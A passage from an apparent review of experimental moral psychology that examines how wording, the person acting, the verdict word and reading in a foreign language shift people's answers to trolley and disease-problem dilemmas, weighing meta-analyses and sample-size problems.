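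Trolley cases are also difficult to code. In the disease problem, a positive *d* means that the "saved" wording moved people toward the certain option and the "die" wording toward the gamble. Trolley cases have no gamble, because pulling the lever and doing nothing both have certain results. McDonald and colleagues therefore coded the utilitarian response as the safe option and the refusal to act as the risky one. They chose this direction because Petrinovich and O'Neill had found more agreement with acting under the Save wording.

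The choice makes sense if the aim is to give the usual effects the same sign. But a positive *d* then means greater caution about risk in one set of studies and greater willingness to sacrifice someone in another, so the average doesn't measure a single psychological quantity. Neither an average of 0.50 nor one of 0.22 shows how far a new wording would move ratings of Switch.

### Losses, victims and the people rescued

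In prospect theory's own formula, loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain, does not produce the disease effect, although it is a popular explanation of these effects. Kühberger cites a meta-analysis of more than 600 estimates in which losses counted about twice as much as gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version of the formula, a gain of *x* is worth *x* to the power 0.88, and a loss of *x* is worth −2.25 times that amount. Ignoring probability weighting, the formula gives the following values.

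- Under the "saved" wording, 200 people for certain are worth about 106, and a one-in-three chance of 600 is worth about 93.
- Under the "die" wording, 400 certain deaths are worth about −438, and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths is worth about −418.

The multiplier of 2.25 applies to both options under the "die" wording, so changing it to 1 or 5 would not change which option is better. The preference reverses because each additional life counts for slightly less than the one before.

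That explanation applies only to choices between a certainty and a gamble, so it cannot extend to Switch. Loss aversion might apply to Switch if the Kill wording makes people see the one death as a loss. But even if a death counted twice as much as a rescue, saving five people would still outweigh killing one.

Attention better explains the wording effect in Switch. On Wiegmann and Waldmann's theory, described in the previous section, a reader can attend to either the rescue or the death that results from turning the trolley. The Save wording directs attention to the five, and the Kill wording to the victim. This predicts the direction of the shift that Petrinovich and O'Neill found, though readers could equally well be responding to the moral condemnation in the word "kill".

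Attention may explain much of the disease effect as well. The usual description of the certain option, "200 people will be saved", leaves out the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble covers both possible outcomes. According to fuzzy-trace theory, developed by the psychologists Valerie Reyna and Charles Brainerd, people reduce such descriptions to their gist. They then prefer "some people will be saved" to "some will be saved or nobody will". When the options are worded in terms of deaths, they prefer "some will die or nobody will" to "some people will die".

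In *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) separated the choice of words from the choice of facts. Each of 1,697 American adults chose between a certain outcome and a gamble in four scenarios, which involved a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire that threatened animals. In the disease scenario, the good side of the certain option is that some people live, and the bad side is that the rest die. The table shows how often people chose the gamble across all four scenarios.

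| Mentioned about the certain option | Mentioned about the gamble | Chose the gamble, "saved" wording | Chose the gamble, "die" wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good side | Bad side | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Good side | Both sides | 23.8% | 25.5% |
| Both sides | Both sides | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Bad side | Both sides | 35.2% | 47.5% |
| Bad side | Good side | 62.0% | 82.3% |

The standard experiment compares the 23.8% in the second row with the 47.5% in the fourth, so it changes both the words and the facts mentioned. Changing only the words makes a difference of 2 to 20 percentage points. Changing only the facts mentioned makes a difference of about 50 points under the "saved" wording and 60 under the "die" wording. The choice of which facts to mention can therefore affect people's answers more than replacing "saved" with "die". In the standard comparison, fewer than half of DeKay's participants took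 the gamble under the "die" wording, so the preference for certainty weakened but did not reverse.

### The objection that "200" means "at least 200"

The psychologist David Mandel objected in 2014 that if the two wordings tell people different things, different answers need not be a mistake. People often use a number as a minimum. Someone with twenty dollars, for example, can truthfully say they have ten. A reader who hears "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" has a good reason to prefer the certain option, since more than 200 might live, while one who hears "at least 400 people will die" has a good reason to avoid it. *Communicating numeric quantities in context* makes the same case, and notes that nearly everybody who has used the problem regards both options as certain.

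Mandel asked 147 people how they had understood the number in a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region. When the description was incomplete, 64% had understood the number as a minimum and 30% as exact. The usual framing effect appeared among those who understood it as a minimum, but not among those who understood it as exact.

In another experiment, he added the word "exactly". With the original wording, 58% chose to save 200 people for certain and 26% chose to let 400 die for certain. With "exactly", the figures were 59% and 43%, so the gap fell from 32 points to 16. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) point out in *Exactly* that each group had only about 38 people and that the fall was not statistically significant. They repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect even with "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn, who also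 uses "exactly" when he runs the problem in his classes, had found 63% and 25% among 250 people.

DeKay's stricter test described the options fully. If 600 people are at risk and the description states that 200 will be saved and 400 will not, neither number can be a minimum. Earlier studies had generally found no framing effect in this condition, but most had fewer than 100 participants in it. DeKay had 477, and a larger share still chose the gamble under the "die" wording (34.9%, against 25.0%).

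The effect was less than half the size of the standard one, so incomplete descriptions account for much of the usual result. People may understand the numbers as minimums, or they may attend to whichever side the experimenter mentions, and completing the description removes both causes at once. But the minimum reading cannot explain the ten points that remain. DeKay's explanation is that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", while "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". The certain option therefore still sounds slightly positive in the "saved" wording and slightly negative in the "die" wording. DeKay added this refinement after seeing the data, although it also fitted the results of an earlier experiment.

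A broader version of the objection applies even when the numbers are exact. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argue that a speaker's choice of words carries information. People tend to describe something by a property when it has more of that property than they expected, so "200 will be saved" may imply that this is a good result. Participants have no way of knowing that the experimenter assigned the wording at random, so they may be making an inference that is reasonable in conversation but misleading in an experiment. The same could happen in Switch, where the story fixes the numbers but participants may take the word "kill" as a sign that the questioner disapproves.

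McDonald and colleagues reply that the objection is controversial and needs a separate argument for each study. They add that it would not change their estimates of how far the answers moved, and that equivalent frames would still reveal unreliability. This is correct, but the estimates measure unreliability only where the two wordings are equivalent, and the pooled average does not separate those studies from the rest.

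### The word that asks for the verdict

Experimenters also choose which moral word to use in a question, and many treat "wrong", "impermissible" and "inappropriate" as interchangeable. O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010), in *Wording effects in moral judgments*, tested this with 15 short stories, including versions of the trolley problem. Participants judged each act using one of four words, "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", and half of them saw the word "morally" in front of it. They were more willing to call an act wrong or inappropriate than forbidden or blameworthy, and they judged disgusting acts more leniently when the question included "morally". But the choice among the four words explained only about 2% of the variation in answers, and O'Hara and colleagues concluded that researchers can legitimately compare studies that use different words.

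In *It's not right but it's permitted*, Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017) asked 660 people to rate sacrifices on seven-point scales for wrongness, blame, impermissibility and unacceptability, and to say whether the agent should make the sacrifice and whether it was the best action. In some versions the act was legal, in some it carried four years in prison, and some did not mention the law. Condemnation averaged 3.35 when the act was legal, 3.90 when the law went unmentioned and 4.37 when the act was a crime. The law affected impermissibility ratings almost twice as much as any other rating, so some people probably take "permissible" to be partly about rules.

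The words "should" and "best action" produced the harshest ratings. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal suggest that these words highlight the calculation of lives, and that people condemn the act to avoid seeming cold. A simpler explanation is that the questions have different correct answers. Someone who thinks the sacrifice is permitted but not required will deny both that it is wrong and that the agent should make it. The second denial is scored as a harsher judgment, although the person's view is the same.

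In a 2008 experiment by Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello, 94% of people who read Switch first called turning the trolley acceptable, and 34% called it obligatory. This 60-point gap is larger than any that a change of wording produced in the standard disease problem, yet the two judgments are consistent.

Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal cite a 2015 study by Gold, Pulford and Colman in which more people said that the trolley should be diverted than said that diverting it was permissible. If both questions are read as purely moral, some of those answers contradict each other, because anything a person morally should do must be morally permissible. The answers are consistent if people took "permissible" to mean allowed by a legal or official rule, which the passer-by might be right to break.

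## Experiments that change who performs the act

Dilemmas also differ in who performs the act. In one widely used version of Switch, written by Joshua Greene and colleagues, "you" are at the controls of the trolley, whereas in Andow's version someone called Abigail makes the decision. To test whether this matters, an experimenter gives half the participants a story about "you" and the other half the same story about a named stranger, then asks both groups the same question. Any difference between their answers is an actor-observer effect.

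### "You" or John at the switch

In *The Actor–Observer Bias and Moral Intuitions*, Nadelhoffer and Feltz (2008) asked undergraduates at Florida State University whether throwing the switch in a trolley problem was morally permissible, even if not obligatory. When the person at the switch was "you", 65% said yes, compared with 90% when it was John, but the two groups had only 43 and 42 students.

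Nadelhoffer and Feltz wanted to add to Sinnott-Armstrong's case against moral intuitionism, the view that people can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. The gap they found between conditions converts to a *d* of about 0.9, as large as the biggest order effects on Switch. But with so few students, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 8 to 42 percentage points.

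### The reversal among philosophers

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, gave a similar test to professional philosophers at an academic conference and to undergraduates at Rutgers University. In their main story, which comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a traveler on a botanical expedition arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers the traveler, as an honored guest, the privilege of killing one villager, and the others will then go free. If the traveler refuses, a soldier will kill all twenty. The villagers are begging the traveler to accept.

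Forty undergraduates and 62 philosophers said whether the traveler, described as either "you" or "Jim", was morally obligated to shoot. Tobia and colleagues also gave Nadelhoffer and Feltz's version of Switch to 49 philosophers. The table shows their results beside those of the Florida students.

| Case and question | Group | Yes, when the agent is "you" | Yes, when the agent is Jim or John |
|---|---|---|---|
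| Villagers: obligatory to shoot? | Undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| Villagers: obligatory to shoot? | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Switch: permissible to turn the trolley? | Undergraduates (2008) | 65% | 90% |
| Switch: permissible to turn the trolley? | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Students were more willing to endorse the killing when somebody else did it, while philosophers were more willing to endorse it when they did it themselves. The gaps were similar in both groups, at 25 to 34 points. Tobia and colleagues concluded that philosophers have the same kind of bias as everyone else, but in the opposite direction.

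All the differences were statistically significant, but some only just. The undergraduate figures for the villagers correspond to 4 students out of 21 and 10 out of 19. If one more student in the first group had said yes, the *p* value, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance, would have risen from just under 0.05 to about 0.10. The philosophers' answers to Switch were probably 24 out of 27 and 14 out of 22, and one changed answer could have made that difference non-significant too. In samples this small, only large differences can reach significance, so the ones that do are likely to exaggerate the true effect.

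### Larger samples

Schwitzgebel (2012) doubted the result as soon as it appeared, because he and Cushman had found almost no effect when they piloted the same manipulation for their study of order effects. In their hostage story, a terrorist offers to help a captive ecologist and eight children escape if the ecologist kills a fellow hostage. The agent was either "Nancy" or "you", and participants used the published study's seven-point scale, on which higher ratings are morally worse. Non-academics, who numbered in the thousands, gave both versions an average of 4.3. Academics outside philosophy averaged 4.6 for "you" and 4.5 for Nancy, and philosophers averaged 3.9 for "you" and 4.2 for Nancy.

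The trolley cases gave similar results. Schwitzgebel (2013) reported that, with Switch and Push combined, no group's averages differed by more than 0.3 points. The largest difference was again among philosophers, who rated the act slightly better when "you" performed it. This is the direction Tobia and colleagues found, but neither difference was significant, with nearly 400 philosophers taking part. In two stories about a life vest on a sinking ship, by contrast, non-philosophers judged "you" more harshly than a stranger by 0.1 or 0.2 points, the direction Nadelhoffer and Feltz found.

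A programming error kept Schwitzgebel and Cushman from using these data in their paper or fully interpreting them. The studies also differed in their response scales, how they recruited participants and how much vivid detail the story included.

*Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, by Horvath and Wiegmann, provides better evidence. This large online study, with preregistered hypotheses and analyses, tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. The change of perspective was the only effect that was not significant in either group, even on a lenient one-tailed test. Horvath and Wiegmann call it "probably a non-effect in both groups."

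Andow also found no effect of who acted in two experiments with about 400 people in total, though he again asked about reasons for and against acting instead of verdicts. In the first experiment, agreement that the death counted against turning the trolley averaged 4.22 on a six-point scale when "you" acted and 4.28 when Abigail did. This is weaker evidence about verdicts, because people could accept the same reasons in both cases and still weigh them differently when they are the ones acting.

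A small effect may well exist, perhaps 0.1 or 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. But an effect as large as the original ones would have been hard to miss in these samples, so the 25-point gap and its reversal among philosophers are probably mostly due to small sample sizes. This effect has the weakest support of the framing effects covered so far.

There is also a psychological reason to expect a small difference. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) measured how much people disliked watching others suffer and how much they disliked performing harmless acts that look violent, such as stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. Across four experiments, aversion to the act predicted condemnation of harm better than the response to the victim's suffering did, whether participants or a third party caused the harm. If people judge John's shove partly by how they would feel about shoving someone,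 replacing John with "you" should not change their judgments much.

### Judging an act and choosing it

Nadelhoffer and Feltz asked both groups what was permissible. Other researchers ask people to predict their own conduct, with the question "Would you do it?" It is easy to change both the pronoun and the verb at once, as in the title of a conference poster by Christman, Singh and Goddard (2018), *Would You Pull the Switch, Should He Pull the Switch?* If a questionnaire did this, nobody could tell which change had affected the answers.

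In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, Tassy, Oullier and colleagues (2013) had 240 students answer both "Is it acceptable to...?" and "Would you...?" about each of 15 moral dilemmas. The students gave a utilitarian response 43% of the time to the first question and 51% of the time to the second. The two kinds of question produced identical results on nine control questions with no moral content, such as whether to repair a television or buy a new one.

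The gap depended on who would be sacrificed. Half of the students read versions in which that person was a relative, a friend or a stranger, and the number of people saved stayed the same.

| Potential victim | Acceptable to sacrifice them | Would sacrifice them |
|---|---|---|
| Parent, child or sibling | 38% | 30% |
| More distant relative, such as a cousin | 42% | 40% |
| Close friend or acquaintance | 43% | 49% |
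| Stranger | 50% | 58% |

Students were more willing to do the act than to approve of it when it involved a stranger, but less willing when it involved a close relative. The differences at the two intermediate levels of closeness were not significant, but closeness had a reliably stronger effect on choice than on judgment.

Some students must therefore have said that they would do something they had just called unacceptable, or that they would refuse to do something they had called acceptable. Neither pair of answers is contradictory. In a comment on Horvath and Wiegmann's study, the philosopher Alastair Norcross says he can think of many situations in which he almost certainly wouldn't do what morality recommends. An answer to "Would you...?" is a prediction, and people can predict that they would act wrongly. The prediction may also be inaccurate. Wiegmann, replying in the same discussion,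 mentions virtual reality experiments in which people were more willing to sacrifice someone than their answers on paper suggest.

It is uncertain whether asking people what they would do raises or lowers utilitarian responses overall. Klenk (2021), in *The Influence of Situational Factors in Sacrificial Dilemmas on Utilitarian Moral Judgments*, pooled two studies with 760 people and found that this question raised utilitarian responses by *g* = 0.36 (*g* is a version of *d* adjusted for small samples). But Klenk included only peer-reviewed work and found signs of publication bias. Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, review a wider set of studies and describe the question's overall effect as inconsistent.

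In one method, researchers write four versions of each dilemma, varying whether acting does more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbids or requires the act. From the answers, they estimate how sensitive people are to consequences, how sensitive they are to norms, and how strongly they prefer to do nothing. When people decide what they would do, rather than judge an act, they give less weight to norms and have a stronger preference for doing nothing. In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, the first change makes them more likely to accept the killing and the second makes them less likely. The two changes can cancel out, so the average hardly moves even though people are answering on different grounds.

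### When the judge stands to gain or lose

In Switch, the bystander is safe either way, so replacing John with "you" changes only the agent. In many other dilemmas, the agent's own life is at risk, so the same replacement also gives participants a personal stake in the outcome. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's ecologist dies if she refuses the terrorist's offer, so the participants who read about "you" were judging an act that would save them. Surveys that put respondents inside a driverless car have the same problem.

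Klenk's review separates cases in which the sacrifice would save the participant from cases in which the participant would die, although the evidence is limited. In one study of 120 people, being among those saved increased utilitarian responses by 0.72. In another, of 122 people, being the one to die reduced them by only 0.11. People may favor themselves, but self-interest alone would predict a larger drop in the second study.

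When Schwitzgebel and Cushman made "you" the victim, non-philosophers judged the killing more favorably, the opposite of what self-interest would predict. Nancy now had to shoot one hostage to save the others, and that hostage was either "you" or somebody else. Non-academics rated the shooting 3.6 when they were the victim and 4.1 when somebody else was (lower is more favorable). Academics outside philosophy showed a similar difference (4.1 against 4.5), and philosophers showed almost none. A story about an officer shooting a crew member to save a submarine produced the same pattern. Schwitzgebel doubts that people are really more lenient about harm to themselves, and suspects that non-philosophers were trying to make a good impression.

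### Whether it matters morally who acts

Tobia and colleagues consider it almost always morally irrelevant whether the person acting is "you" or John, if everything else is held constant. If an act is permissible for one person, they argue, it is hard to see how it could be wrong for another in the same situation. Changing who benefits, or whether the victim is the reader's brother, is more than framing because many moral theories treat these facts as relevant. Changing "Is it permissible?" to "Would you?" is also more than framing because it asks a different question.

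Many moral theories make a person's duties depend on that person's own position, but they don't justify judging Jim differently from a reader in his place, because they tie duties to whoever acts. On such a theory, parents owe more to their own children than to other people's, and someone may have to refrain from killing even when this allows others to kill more. Williams used the story of the villagers to make a related point against utilitarianism, that it matters to Jim that *he* would be doing the killing. If the reader may refuse because the killing would be theirs, Jim may refuse for the same reason, and the reader can see that he may.

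The theories do allow a gap between what an observer hopes for and what the agent must do. Someone can hope that Jim shoots, because nineteen people would live, and still think he is entitled to refuse. If some undergraduates answered the question about Jim by saying what they hoped he would do, that could explain why 53% called the shooting obligatory for him and only 19% called it obligatory for themselves. They would have misread the question, and nobody has tested whether this happened.

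Demaree-Cotton offers the other defense, that people know their own motives and abilities but not John's. Tobia and colleagues consider a similar suggestion, that philosophers trust their own motives more than those of ordinary people like Jim. They reply that anyone who makes this suggestion must show both that philosophers believe this and that the belief is true.

Even then, the motive may not matter. Wiegmann discusses a case in which a man can divert a shark from five swimmers toward one. If the man asked for advice, Wiegmann says, it would be strange to answer that it depends on his intentions. Motives bear more on how much to blame him than on whether he should do it. Ability is more likely to matter, because a person who knows that they would freeze at the lever has a reason to doubt that they are obligated to pull it. But this doubt about obligation gives the Florida students no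 reason to think that turning the trolley was less *permissible* for them than for John.

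## Experiments that change the language of the dilemma

Translating a trolley dilemma doesn't change who is in it or how many die, so someone who understands both versions has no obvious reason to judge them differently. To test whether people do, experimenters recruit readers of two languages and give some of them the dilemma in their native language and the rest in a language they learned later. A difference between the two groups' answers is called a foreign-language effect.

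### Push in a second language

*Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) reported the two experiments on which most later work builds. In the first, 317 people in the United States, Korea, France and Israel read Push and decided whether to push the man. They had started learning the foreign language at age 14 on average, and the researchers excluded anyone who misunderstood the story.

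| Native language | Foreign language | Pushed, native language | Pushed, foreign language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | English | 0% | 7.5% |
| English | Spanish | 28% | 44% |
| English | French | 20% | 33% |
| English or Spanish | Hebrew | 10% | 75% |

Overall, 20% of participants chose to push the man when the dilemma was in their native language, and 33% did when it was in a foreign one. The Hebrew group had only 18 members, and without it the figures were 21% and 31%.

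The second experiment had 725 participants, either native Spanish speakers who had learned English or native English speakers who had learned Spanish. They read both Push and Switch. The share who chose to push the man rose from 18% in the native language to 44% in the foreign one, while the share who chose to turn the trolley barely changed, from 81% to 80%.

Costa and colleagues' results from both groups suggest that neither Spanish itself nor the culture associated with it makes people more willing to sacrifice someone. English speakers pushed more often in Spanish (40%) than in English (18%), but Spanish speakers pushed more often in English (47%) than in Spanish (19%).

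People who struggle with a language may answer at random, which would move any percentage toward 50%. The Switch dilemma provides a check on this. Random answers alone could have raised acceptance of pushing from 18% to 44% only if about four in five participants had given them, and acceptance in Switch would then have fallen to about 56%.

The second experiment has one weakness that including Switch does not fully remove. Everyone in a classroom read the dilemmas in the same language, so differences between classes could be mistaken for differences between languages. The analysis treated the students as if the researchers had assigned each of them a language individually.

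### Smaller averages in the meta-analyses

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, pooled 46 samples with 9,672 people and found a small average effect, with a *g* of 0.23 (*g* is read like *d*). The effect was larger for personal dilemmas such as Push, in which the agent harms the victim directly (0.32), than for impersonal ones such as Switch (0.11). A *g* of 0.32 would raise the share who push from 20% to about 31%, which is close to the result of Costa and colleagues' first experiment and less than half the shift in their second.

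Zhu and colleagues report in their abstract that there was no effect for impersonal dilemmas, but the 95% confidence interval in their table is 0.03 to 0.20. The effect is therefore probably real but tiny, and would raise acceptance of Switch from 81% to about 84%. It was 0.05 in experiments that asked for a yes or no and 0.27 in those that used rating scales, but only eight results used rating scales, and four of those came from one experiment.

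Circi and Russo (2021), in *The foreign language effect on decision-making*, combined 38 experiments on moral choices with nine on risk and found that people more readily accept harm for better outcomes when using a foreign language. Bialek, Milczarski and colleagues (2025), in *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral when judged*, give the average effect from that analysis as 0.22, almost the same as Zhu's.

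Del Maschio, Crespi and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-making depends on language*, pooled 91 results on moral and risky choices and found an odds ratio of 1.34, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.16. They estimate that the odds ratio in a similar new study could fall anywhere from 0.29 to 6.11. Because most of that range is above 1, they expect the great majority of such studies to find the effect. This is too optimistic, because an odds ratio of 0.29 is as large an effect in the opposite direction as 3.4 is in the usual one. On a logarithmic scale, which treats the two directions equally, roughly a third of similar studies would have a true effect in the opposite direction.

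The pooled figure may also be slightly too low. The table in Del Maschio and colleagues lists 32 of 180 native-language readers in Costa's second experiment as making the "emotional" choice in Push, but those 32 (18%) are the ones who pushed, which is the utilitarian choice. If the calculations used the columns as printed, the best-known results in the field were counted as evidence against the effect. This might also help explain why the analysis found no difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

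Publication bias is a more serious concern. *The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) is a registered report, meaning that reviewers assessed the plan before data collection began. The researchers gave 24 dilemmas to 150 native English speakers in the United States who also knew Spanish. They planned the sample to detect an odds ratio of 1.64, taken from an earlier meta-analysis, but found 0.98 (95% interval 0.70 to 1.38). They list several other null results and suspect that journals have favored positive ones.

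### Fluency and the distance between languages

If the effect comes from how foreign a language feels, it should be smaller when people are more fluent and when the two languages are more alike. The meta-analyses conflict on both predictions. Of these, *Not all bilinguals are the same* (Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura, 2022) most clearly supports the first prediction, and it found the effect in personal dilemmas.

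| Meta-analysis | Fluency in the foreign language | Distance between the languages |
|---|---|---|
| Circi and Russo | Made no difference | Similarity changed the size of the effect |
| Del Maschio and colleagues | Made no difference | Not tested |
| Stankovic and colleagues | Effect smaller in people who said they read the language well | Tested, but reading ability was the best predictor |
| Zhu and colleagues | Not tested | Language family made no difference |

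The measures of fluency and of similarity between languages are crude. Most experimenters ask people to rate their own fluency, and a meta-analysis usually has only each sample's average. Language family is an even cruder measure, because it puts the pair Swedish and Norwegian in the same category as the pair English and Spanish.

Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinguals on the footbridge*, converted self-ratings of fluency from 57 experiments to a 0–100% scale and divided the samples at 70%. In personal dilemmas, the foreign-language effect appeared consistently in samples below 70% and unpredictably in samples above it. In impersonal dilemmas, fluency rarely mattered. The review counts significant and non-significant results instead of pooling effect sizes, so a small study that missed a real effect counts as evidence of no effect. Still, its findings fit the pattern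 within Costa and colleagues' second experiment, where using a foreign language raised the rate of pushing by 32 percentage points among less fluent participants and 20 among more fluent ones.

Fluency may also explain the null result in the registered report. Hu's participants rated their Spanish at 5.5 out of 7 on average, which is 75% on the common scale, and had started learning it at about age seven. Their answers are good evidence that fluent speakers show little or no effect, but weaker evidence about people who learned a language at school and read it with some effort.

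The best evidence on distance comes from Dylman and Champoux-Larsson's (2020) experiments with Swedish speakers. According to Del Maschio and colleagues' table, 13% chose to push the man in Swedish and 31% in French, whereas Norwegian made almost no difference (18% and 21%). The Swedes rated their Norwegian at 5.1 out of 10 and their French at 4.6, so fluency alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two. English made no difference either, but they rated their English much higher, at 7.6.

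### Emotion, deliberation, norms and comprehension

Costa and colleagues attribute the effect to weaker emotion. According to *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), words such as "death" and "cancer" produce smaller changes in skin conductance in a language that people learned formally after the age of seven. If horror at the shove stops people from pushing, they should push more often in a language that arouses less horror. Their answers to Switch, which arouses less horror to begin with, should hardly change. The same idea could explain why, in a 2012 study by Keysar, Hayakawa and An, the difference between the "saved" and "die" wordings of the disease problem affected people's choices less in a foreign language.

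Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015), in *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, measured emotion directly. Using a foreign language weakened emotion in both Push and Switch but changed verdicts only in Push, and the drop in emotion did not account for that change. Miozzo and colleagues tested Italians who had spoken a regional language since childhood. Venetian and Italian aroused equally strong emotions, but people's decisions differed between the two languages, which is also hard to explain on the emotional account.

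The second explanation is that a foreign language makes people think harder. They read more slowly, so they may rely less on their first reaction and count the lives instead. Costa and colleagues found some support for this: 60% of those tested in the foreign language solved at least one of three reasoning puzzles, compared with 47% of those tested in their native language. But Hu and colleagues cite two other studies that found no such difference.

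Their own experiment is a better test. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, said how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to reconsider. In Spanish, their foreign language, they felt less sure of their first answers, spent about 17 seconds reconsidering instead of 9, and had about twice the odds of changing their minds. Yet their answers were neither more nor less utilitarian. Other experiments test more directly whether deliberation changes moral verdicts in general.

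Geipel and colleagues propose instead that people have less access to moral and social norms in a foreign language. Children learn from conversations with their families what is forbidden, and memories keep some trace of the language in which people formed them. In further stories, using a foreign language changed people's judgments when the act broke a norm. The 2026 overview describes experiments in which people using a foreign language were less harsh in judging offenses such as jumping a queue or cleaning a toilet with the national flag.

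Hu and Navarrete's experiment on lying distinguishes this explanation from general leniency. When using a foreign language, people judged selfish lies more acceptable and kind lies less acceptable. Greater leniency alone would not have made kind lies less acceptable. The evidence from everyday offenses is still thin, however. Zhu and colleagues estimate an average effect of 0.12, with an interval that includes zero.

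Poor comprehension is another possible explanation. Random answering cannot account for the results in Switch, but readers may follow the plot of a story and still miss some of its moral weight. *Does a Foreign Language Make Us More Rational, or Just Less Capable* (Dias Costa, 2026) argues that people working in a weaker language fall back on the reason that is easiest to state. It takes much less language to say that one person died so that five could live than to explain why nobody may use a stranger as a tool.

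The argument helps correct the view that bilinguals reason better in their second language, because it does not treat the utilitarian response as the rational one. However, it remains untested. Dias Costa predicts that greater reading effort will go with less detailed justifications even when people make the same choice, but most of the experiments recorded only the choice. It is also unclear why people who only tick "yes" or "no" would need to put their reasons into words.

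### Separating outcomes from rules

A person who agrees to push the man may care a great deal about the five, or may simply not mind killing. The usual question cannot distinguish the two. In 2013 the psychologists Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski applied a method called process dissociation to this problem. It adds dilemmas in which outcomes and rules both oppose the harm, such as killing one person to spare five others minor injuries. Someone who cares about outcomes will refuse, but someone who does not mind killing may still agree.

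The method assumes that concern for outcomes determines a person's answer with probability *U*. If it does not, a rule against harm determines the answer with probability *D*. If neither does, the person accepts the harm. The probability of refusing is then as follows.

- In an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, only the rule leads to refusal, so the chance is (1 − *U*) × *D*.
- When outcomes and the rule both oppose the harm, the chance is *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*.

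Subtracting the first from the second gives *U*, and dividing the first by (1 − *U*) gives *D*. The invented figures below show why this matters.

| Language | Refuses in ordinary dilemmas | Refuses when both oppose the harm | *U* | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Foreign | 46% | 66% | 0.20 | 0.58 |

The foreign language made people care less about both outcomes and the rule. Acceptance in the ordinary dilemmas still rose from 50% to 54% because concern for the rule had fallen. Those dilemmas alone would therefore suggest that people had become slightly more utilitarian.

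Studies disagree on how a foreign language affects concern for rules and concern for outcomes. Hayakawa and colleagues found in 2017 that it reduced concern for rules and did not increase concern for outcomes. Muda and colleagues found in 2018 that it reduced both. Białek and colleagues found the same in 2019, using the related method from the previous section that also measures a preference for doing nothing. The 2026 overview concludes that both concerns weaken and that concern for rules weakens more. Hu and colleagues used process dissociation in a second study of 121 people and found no significant change in either.

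These results count most heavily against the idea that people think harder in a foreign language. Counting lives more carefully should raise *U*, and none of these studies found an increase in *U*. The results do not show whether a foreign language weakens emotion or access to norms, since either could lower *D*. Neither explanation obviously accounts for a fall in *U*.

Bialek and colleagues use a simple model to explain why a foreign language changes answers to Push more than answers to Switch. Suppose that in Push the pull of the rule is 10 and the pull of the outcomes is 8, and that a foreign language weakens both by a quarter, to 7.5 and 6. The difference shrinks from 2 to 1.5, so more people push. In Switch, they suppose that both pulls start at 8 and fall to 6, so they stay equal and answers don't change.

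The second half of the model does not fit the data. Equal pulls should divide people evenly, but 81% of Costa and colleagues' participants turned the trolley in their native language, so the pull of the outcomes must be stronger in Switch. Weakening both pulls by a quarter would then narrow the gap between them and make people less willing to turn the trolley. Acceptance did not fall in that experiment, and on average across experiments it rises very slightly. The model works better if the rule weakens by a larger proportion than the outcomes do, as the 2026 overview suggests. Gawronski and Ng leave open the possibility that the effect is small and unreliable.

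### Languages learned outside the classroom

Most of this evidence comes from people who learned a foreign language at school. Bialek and colleagues instead interviewed 103 people in Tanzania who spoke Chagga natively and had picked up Swahili, the national language, informally. Each heard two stories, both in Chagga or both in Swahili, about a man who saves five people from a wildebeest stampede by causing one person's death. In one story he guides the herd toward a villager, and in the other he asks an unsuspecting person to make a loud noise, which draws the herd to that person.

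On ten-point scales, people who heard the stories in Swahili rated the man 1.15 points more moral and about one point braver than people who heard them in Chagga. The effect was about the same in both stories, although the sample was too small to detect any but a large difference between them. The researchers did not measure how well participants knew Swahili, and nobody independently checked the translations. Because the study included no native Swahili speakers who had learned Chagga, a difference in wording between the two versions could have produced the result. A study of Hadza people, also in Tanzania, found a smaller increase of 6.2 percentage points in willingness to sacrifice someone, which was not statistically significant.

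Regional languages in Italy show a similar effect, and *Foreign and Regional Languages Make You Less Deontological* extends the comparison to regional languages. *The moral Foreign Language effect beyond the L2*, a survey experiment with people who spoke at least three languages, found no significant difference between answers in the second language and the third. If these results hold up, the effect does not depend on formal lessons, and it may depend less on how well people know a language than on where and with whom they use it.

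Bialek and colleagues warn that psychologists who compare moral views across countries may mistake an effect of language for a difference between cultures. These studies often need an interpreter or a widely spoken second language, so researchers might interview Poles in Polish but Chagga speakers in Swahili. Online surveys that offer only a few languages carry the same risk. Costa and colleagues' design is the best safeguard because it tests each group in both languages, but it requires enough people in each group who can read the other's language. Where there are too few, researchers can at least test everyone in their native language and have a second translator check the wording.

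## Studies of professional philosophers

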